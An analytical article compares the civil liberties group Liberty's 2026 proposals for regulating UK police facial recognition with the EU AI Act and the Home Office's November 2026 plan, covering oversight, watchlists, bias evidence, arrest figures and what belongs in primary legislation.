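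The ban leaves unresolved whether biometrics could be used retrospectively to identify somebody who commits a serious assault during a march. Liberty accepted that protesters can expect anonymity "unless their conduct presents reasonable grounds for arrest", which would seem to allow a search for the attacker. But it also endorsed United Nations guidance against using biometrics to identify people before, during or after protests, and that guidance would not allow the search.

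Liberty wanted the UK to copy the Act's ban on building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or CCTV. It also wanted to stop police using private search tools such as PimEyes, which Metropolitan Police computers had accessed 2,337 times in three months. The Act may not cover such use, because it targets systems that create or expand these databases and does not expressly mention police who only search them. Liberty also opposed searches of passport, immigration and driving licence photographs, because people supplied these for other purposes. If Parliament allowed such searches anyway, Liberty wanted an independent body to oversee them and to limit them to the most serious offences.

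Liberty supported a wider ban on emotion recognition "in principle", because it said the systems lack a scientific basis and can reinforce stereotypes about disability and culture. The EU ban covers workplaces and schools, but not the British stations where Network Rail had tested the technology. As an alternative, Liberty suggested that a new oversight body could reject any tool that failed tests of scientific validity, discrimination and effect on rights. Such a body could deal with new products more quickly than a list of bans, but its effect would depend on how strict its tests were.

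Liberty's response included predictive policing among the practices that Article 5 of the Act bans, but the article's ban is much narrower than that. It prohibits using AI to assess a person's risk of committing an offence solely from profiling or personality traits. It does not cover software that predicts where crimes will happen, and it exempts tools that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime when that assessment already rests on objective facts. Copying this provision would not give Britain the ban on predictive policing that Liberty sought in 2023.

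Liberty similarly listed "biometric categorisation based on sensitive characteristics" as a prohibited practice. The Act bans using biometric data to infer someone's race, religion or sexual orientation, among other things, but has an exception for categorising such data in law enforcement. Liberty left out this exception, which matters because its proposal is about policing.

### Whether Liberty has retreated from a ban

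In 2023 Liberty wrote of facial recognition that "the tech just should not be used". By 2026 it was saying that the EU's rules, including their exceptions, "generally strike the right balance" between rights and policing. These positions are hard to reconcile, because the exceptions allow some uses of the technology.

Liberty's petition *Oppose Facial Recognition*, however, still says that police should be banned from using live facial recognition on the public. It also calls for laws that "at the very least" require independent approval and limit what police can use the technology for. This suggests that the measures Liberty recommended to the Home Office are the least it would accept. In its 2026 response, Liberty also complained that the consultation assumed that use would grow and did not ask whether police should have the technology at all.

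The consultation explains much of the change. Ministers had asked how to regulate police facial recognition, so demanding only a ban would have given Liberty little influence over the details. When the consultation opened, Liberty called for strict safeguards and a halt to further expansion (*Facial recognition consultation opportunity for safeguards*, 2025).

Liberty has retreated more clearly on other uses. In 2023 it called for a ban on facial recognition without limiting the ban to live cameras, and cited the EU's proposed ban on most retrospective identification. It now accepts retrospective searches for a fairly broad range of offences, and its petition calls for a ban only on live use. An older petition, *Resist Facial*, also called for a ban on private companies using facial recognition in publicly accessible places. In 2026 Liberty said separate rules might be more appropriate for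 companies, although its proposed law would apply whenever their use involved the police.

### Objections to copying the EU

Statewatch, an ally of Liberty that monitors civil liberties in Europe, signed the July 2024 letter but later warned the Home Office against basing a British law on the EU AI Act. In *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework*, it called the Act's safeguards "at best vague and at worst circumventable". It argued that live facial recognition could not be regulated effectively and should be prohibited. If the government allowed exceptions, Statewatch wanted an independent body with the power to refuse each request, which is close to Liberty's proposal.

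EDRi gave more detailed criticisms in May 2024. The Act allows live identification to prevent a "foreseeable" terrorist attack, which could permit speculative use. Annex II includes offences, such as environmental crime and sabotage, for which catching a suspect may not be urgent. Police can withhold sensitive operational information from the authorities that monitor them, and the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security. EDRi also feared that some countries would let a police body authorise police operations. The Act requires an "independent" authority, which should prevent this, but whether it does depends largely on how national laws define independence.

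Others also considered the exceptions too wide. Austria's government said they allowed disproportionate interference with rights. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) argued that the Act had failed to ban real-time identification effectively.

EDRi's broader objection was that the Act could make live facial recognition seem legitimate. No EU country had explicitly allowed it before, and the Act now gives governments a model for doing so. This objection is weaker against a similar law in Britain, where police already use the cameras under general powers. A British statute adopting the EU's list of purposes would end many current police uses. But it would also give the remaining uses a firmer legal basis, making it harder to bring another challenge like Bridges. Parliament could later add offences to the list without reconsidering whether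 to allow the technology.

The Act's limits may also be stronger than its critics suggest, depending on how courts read them. EDRi itself argued that because police may only "confirm" someone's identity, they must already know whom they are looking for, which would rule out general searches of a crowd. Liberty's 2026 response did not mention this condition, which could restrict live facial recognition more than the list of offences does.

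## The UK's planned facial recognition law measured against Liberty's proposal

On 4 November 2026, the Home Office promised a law on police facial recognition that would create a watchdog, require independent tests for bias and require police to have intelligence that justifies using the technology. Liberty had asked for much of this in February. It had also asked for a short list of permitted purposes, independent authorisation for every live use and a complete ban at protests, none of which the Home Office announced.

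### From the consultation to the decision

Yvette Cooper, then Home Secretary, announced plans for a legal framework in July 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society*. A ten-week consultation opened on 4 December. In her foreword to the Home Office paper *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, the policing minister, Sarah Jones, said the law must balance the seriousness of the harm police want to prevent against individual rights. Liberty (2025) was glad that the public would have a say, but disappointed that ministers had begun by promising to increase use.

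On 26 January 2026, with more than two weeks of the consultation left, the government published a white paper on policing. Biometric Update's *UK government defending police use of facial recognition* reported that the plans included 40 more vans for live facial recognition. Liberty (2026) accused the government of "undermining its own consultation". The white paper left the law's content open, but a government that had just paid for the vans was less likely to accept limits that would leave them idle.

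On 21 April the High Court (2026) dismissed a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's policy on live facial recognition. The claimants were Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife campaigner whom the technology had wrongly identified, and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch. The court found that the policy contained "adequate and lawful constraints". It stressed that it was not judging the merits of the technology, but its ruling weakened the argument that police needed a new statute to use the cameras lawfully. The case for a statute now rests more on what Parliament ought to allow.

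The King's Speech on 13 May confirmed that the Police Reform Bill would contain the new framework. Liberty (2026) welcomed this, but said safeguards should have existed before the cameras reached high streets.

Liberty and 11 other groups then signed a joint statement of the "minimum, necessary protections" they wanted in the bill. It kept the main elements of Liberty's February proposal but was stricter in places. Police would have to exhaust other ways of finding a person before using live cameras. They could not use the cameras at schools, places of worship, health centres or polling stations, whereas Liberty had asked only for guidelines in February that respected people's greater expectation of privacy there. The groups also opposed retrospective searches of databases that include people who have no convictions and are not under investigation. The Police National Database, which holds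 custody photographs, still contains millions of pictures of people police never charged, so forces might have to remove these before they could search it.

One signatory was the End Violence Against Women Coalition. Its support matters because the Home Office defends facial recognition partly as a way to reduce violence against women and girls.

In August, Liberty and seven other groups asked Nottinghamshire Police to halt its plan to introduce live facial recognition (Collings, 2026, *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police*). Liberty does not appear to have commented publicly on the November decision, so its earlier requests are the best guide to its likely view.

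### What the government promised

The framework will cover police and other public bodies in England and Wales that use biometrics for law enforcement or certain safeguarding work, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says police use must be "intelligence led and proportionate", which it explains as using the technology only when officers believe wanted people could be in the area. It also promises a statutory code of practice that sets standards for all forces, and a separate code for businesses, including shops, that use facial recognition against crime.

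The announcement does not mention an offence threshold, independent authorisation or a ban on use at protests. Nor does the introduction to the government's full response, which calls the proposals "high-level". William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees police use of these technologies, was still asking on 17 November how the law would measure necessity and proportionality. This suggests the response set no firm threshold. The government had not yet put the bill before Parliament, so it could still add any of these three safeguards.

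| Issue | Liberty's proposal, February 2026 | Home Office announcement, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes of live use | Three purposes, with a list of serious offences | Intelligence-led and proportionate use; no list mentioned |
| Permission for live use | Independent authorisation every time | Not mentioned |
| Protests | Complete ban | Not mentioned |
| Retrospective searches | Only for a "qualifying offence", such as burglary | No separate threshold mentioned |
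| Watchlists | Made for each operation, with a higher bar for children | Police must believe wanted people could be in the area |
| Bias | Testing, set thresholds, impact assessments and public reporting | Independent testing for bias by age, gender and race |
| Watchdog | Power to compel compliance | Advice and scrutiny; court action in extreme cases |
| Businesses | Separate rules, except where police become involved | Separate legal code |

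The plan is closest to Liberty's proposal on which organisations the law should cover. Liberty had argued that a law covering only the police would miss bodies that work closely with them. It cited Hammersmith and Fulham Council, which planned to spend £3.2 million on surveillance technology, including live facial recognition cameras, and said the scheme could not operate without a police support team. The government has now agreed to include other public bodies.

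### A missing child and a suspected shoplifter

Suppose a 12-year-old is missing and police think the child may pass through a particular railway station. Liberty's proposal would let them use live facial recognition, because searching for missing people is one of the three purposes it permits. Police would need independent authorisation first, or soon afterwards in an emergency, and would make a watchlist for that operation. The proposal would allow children on watchlists only for safeguarding or where there is a serious risk of harm, and this search would qualify. It would also require 14 days' public notice of live deployments, except in urgent cases.

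The government's scheme would very probably allow the search for a missing child too, because the framework will cover some safeguarding work, even though the child is not "wanted" in the usual sense. The main difference from Liberty's proposal is that police might not need anyone else's permission. Nothing in the announcement would clearly prevent them from looking for thousands of suspects at the same time, although the proportionality rule might.

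Liberty's proposal is less clear about recorded footage. Its threshold for retrospective searches requires an offence, so officers could not rely on it to search the previous day's CCTV for the child's face. Liberty presumably did not intend to forbid such searches, since it wanted looser rules for retrospective searches than for live ones, but a law based on its proposal would need to allow them explicitly.

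The two schemes differ much more over someone caught stealing on a shop's camera. Liberty would not let police look for this person with live facial recognition, because theft is not on the EU list of serious offences that Liberty adopted. Police also could not compare the picture with custody photographs, because ordinary theft is not a qualifying offence. If the shop used its own facial recognition and alerted the police, the same rules would apply to what the police did next. These limits would apply even if the person stole from the same shop every week. Officers could still circulate the picture or ask colleagues whether they recognised the suspect.

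Under the government's scheme, whether police could use facial recognition to look for a shoplifter would depend on what counts as proportionate. Jones said she would not expect police to use it over an unpaid parking fine, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*. Shoplifting is more serious, and the Home Office's *Options assessment* (2025) listed helping to find and arrest "people wanted for criminal offences" as one use of the technology, which would include thieves. The consultation also asked whether the number of offences should affect how seriously the law treats a case. If it does, police could more easily justify looking for a prolific shoplifter than for someone suspected of a single theft.

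Liberty's rule would be easier to enforce, because a court can check whether an offence is on a list. But it could prevent police from using an effective tool against someone who causes a lot of harm through repeated minor offences. The government's test can account for such cases, but it leaves more to police judgement. Excessive discretion was one of the faults the Court of Appeal found in Bridges, so much will depend on how far the code of practice limits it.

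### Liberty's tests for the watchdog

Liberty told the Home Office that the new law would depend on the strength of its oversight body. To find out what makes such bodies effective, it turned to the International Network of Civil Liberties Organizations (INCLO), a group of 15 national organisations that includes Liberty. INCLO examined nine bodies in eight jurisdictions, including France's data protection regulator, Hong Kong's anti-corruption commission and Kenya's police oversight authority. Liberty drew five tests from the study:

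- The law should clearly define the body's powers and remit.
- The body should be independent in its appointments and its work.
- It should have enough money, staff and technical expertise.
- It should be able to publish findings and require organisations to act on them.
- It should report regularly to the public.

The Kenyan authority shows that legal powers are not enough. The law protects it from outside interference, but a lack of money has limited its ability to handle complaints. The French regulator, by contrast, could process more complaints than it received in 2024, even though it received a record number.

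The INCLO study is a limited guide to the British watchdog. Four of the nine bodies are public audit offices, and none specialises in police technology. The study also covers too few struggling bodies to show which features matter most. The five tests are sensible, but the study is stronger evidence that a watchdog can meet them than that meeting them would be enough.

The government plans to set up the watchdog by statute, which should help it meet the first test. The government calls the watchdog independent but has not yet said who will appoint its head. Ministers will write the police code in consultation with the watchdog, so they will keep considerable control over the rules it enforces. Liberty wanted the watchdog itself to set rules on bias.

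On enforcement, the Home Office says the watchdog could take action leading to a court injunction that stops a force from using the technology. This would be a significant improvement on Bridges, where an individual had to bring the case and obtained only a declaration. The US Federal Trade Commission, one of the bodies INCLO studied, also seeks injunctions. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, can impose a ban itself, whereas the British watchdog would have to persuade a court. The government expects such action only in "extreme cases".

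### Watchlists and bias

Liberty used the Metropolitan Police's published log of deployments to argue that the force's watchlists are too broad. Every deployment in 2025 used a list of between 14,919 and 16,883 people. The lists hardly changed between places as far apart as Woolwich and Wembley. Most of those recorded in early 2026 were even larger. All were many times longer than the usual lists in the trials that led to the Bridges case.

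The log supports Liberty's claim that the force was not choosing names for each location. It does not show that the people on the lists were wanted for minor offences, because the size of a list doesn't indicate what anyone on it has done. The figures also show a weakness in the government's new rule, since with 16,000 names on a list, officers could almost always say that somebody on it might be nearby. The rule would restrict police much more if they needed a reason to expect each person on the list to be there.

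Liberty also cited the force's annual report on live facial recognition, which recorded ten false alerts in the year to September 2025, eight of them involving Black people. This is worrying, but the sample is small, and the explanation depends partly on who walked past the cameras. If the system had treated everyone alike and half the passers-by had been Black, eight or more of ten false alerts would involve Black people about one time in 18. If 30% had been Black, this would happen only about once in 630 times. Without the actual proportion, bias in the software cannot be separated from the effect of where police put the cameras.

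Other evidence is mixed. The Metropolitan Police relies on a study that it says found no bias at the setting the force uses, but according to Liberty, an expert called the study "insufficient to support the claims being made". Essex Police suspended its use of live facial recognition in March 2026 over concerns about accuracy and bias. Computer Weekly reported that a Cambridge study published that month found the technology was more likely to correctly identify Black people than people from other ethnic groups, and men than women. Better recognition of Black people on a watchlist is a different problem from false alerts, but it could still lead police to stop more of them than equally wanted white people.

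The evidence of bias is strongest for retrospective searches. Citing a Home Office disclosure in December 2025, Liberty said that at certain settings the tool used with the Police National Database had a false positive rate of 9.9% for Black women, against 0.1% for white women. These figures probably come from tests by the National Physical Laboratory, whose evaluation of the tool is linked in *Stakeholders Invited to Contribute to Home Office Consultation on Facial Recognition*. They do not measure how many people police wrongly questioned or arrested. Liberty acknowledged that nobody knew the tool's effect in practice, and hoped a review by the police inspectorate would help clarify it.

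Liberty Investigates reported that police had known about the bias and successfully lobbied to keep using the settings that produced it. This matters for the government's plan because a test can reveal bias without stopping police from choosing a biased setting. Liberty wanted the watchdog to set the thresholds as well as check the software. The Home Office says a replacement tool, available from 2027, has proved accurate and free of bias, but does not specify in its announcement who will control the settings.

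### Arrests and crime

The Home Office describes facial recognition as the biggest breakthrough in catching criminals since DNA matching. Its main recent evidence comes from Croydon in south London, where the Metropolitan Police tested fixed live cameras between October 2025 and March 2026. The pilot led to 173 arrests, including those of suspects wanted for rape, kidnap and sexual assault. The force reported that overall crime in the area fell 10.5% compared with the previous year, and that offences linked to violence against women and girls fell 21%.

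The arrests are good evidence that the cameras helped police find people, but they do not show how many of those people police would have found anyway, or how many were convicted. The announcement also gives no breakdown by offence, so it is impossible to tell how many of the arrests Liberty's proposal would have prevented.

The fall in crime is much weaker evidence. The Home Office compared crime in Croydon with earlier levels there and mentioned no comparison area without cameras. Crime may have been falling across London, police may have taken other measures in Croydon, or some offenders may have moved elsewhere. A comparison with similar areas over the same months would help rule out these explanations.

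At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching court orders or the requirement to keep police informed of their details. The Home Office sees this as evidence that cameras can help manage dangerous people. But police also stopped the other 79 people without arresting them for such breaches, which is a drawback of using cameras this way. Liberty's three purposes would not cover these routine checks.

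Al Murray, the director of PoliceAI, said facial recognition could help officers identify offenders faster and spend more time protecting victims. Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, compared it to fingerprints and DNA and stressed that an officer makes the final decision. The trade association techUK said its members supported clear and consistent regulation, which it considered crucial to public support. None of them defended the current patchwork of rules, so they disagree with Liberty mainly about how strict the new rules should be.

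The consultation is also hard to use as a measure of what the public wants. The Home Office received 1,261 online submissions and 588 email responses but did not treat them as representative. It also considered a representative survey of 3,920 adults in England and Wales. The department reports strong support for police use, along with demand for better safeguards. Ministers cannot tell from this general support whether people would accept live cameras for finding shoplifters.

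On 25 November, the Home Affairs Committee announced an inquiry into whether new police technologies, including live facial recognition, are delivering their intended benefits (*New inquiry*, 2026). The bill could reach Parliament before the committee reaches its conclusions.

### What belongs in the Act itself

Even if the government agreed to stricter limits, it would have to decide whether to put them in the Act or in a code that is easier to change. In *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (2026), Asress Gikay, a legal academic at Brunel University of London, recommended putting the general rules, main safeguards and oversight arrangements in an Act and the details in secondary legislation. He argued that this would let the law adapt as technology changes.

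The government's combination of an Act and a statutory code has a similar structure. This would spare Parliament from passing a new Act for every new product. But if the limits on watchlists or offences were only in the code, a future government could loosen them with less scrutiny. Liberty's proposal avoids much of this risk by putting the permitted purposes in legislation. Liberty also wanted the Act to set out the watchdog's powers.

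Webster had suggested a stricter way to make the law flexible. In the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *BSCC Response to Home Office Consultation*, he proposed prohibiting any use that the framework did not specifically allow, unless Parliament debated and approved a change. Police could still adopt new technology, but only after the law allowed it.

In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomed the government's decision as an important step towards a clear legal basis. He was pleased that the watchdog would have compliance powers and that the framework would extend beyond the police. But he said the plan lacked detail in several key areas, and asked which safeguards would be in the Act and which in the code, who would judge whether a particular technology was acceptable, how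 the rules for businesses would be enforced, and whether the watchdog would have enough resources.
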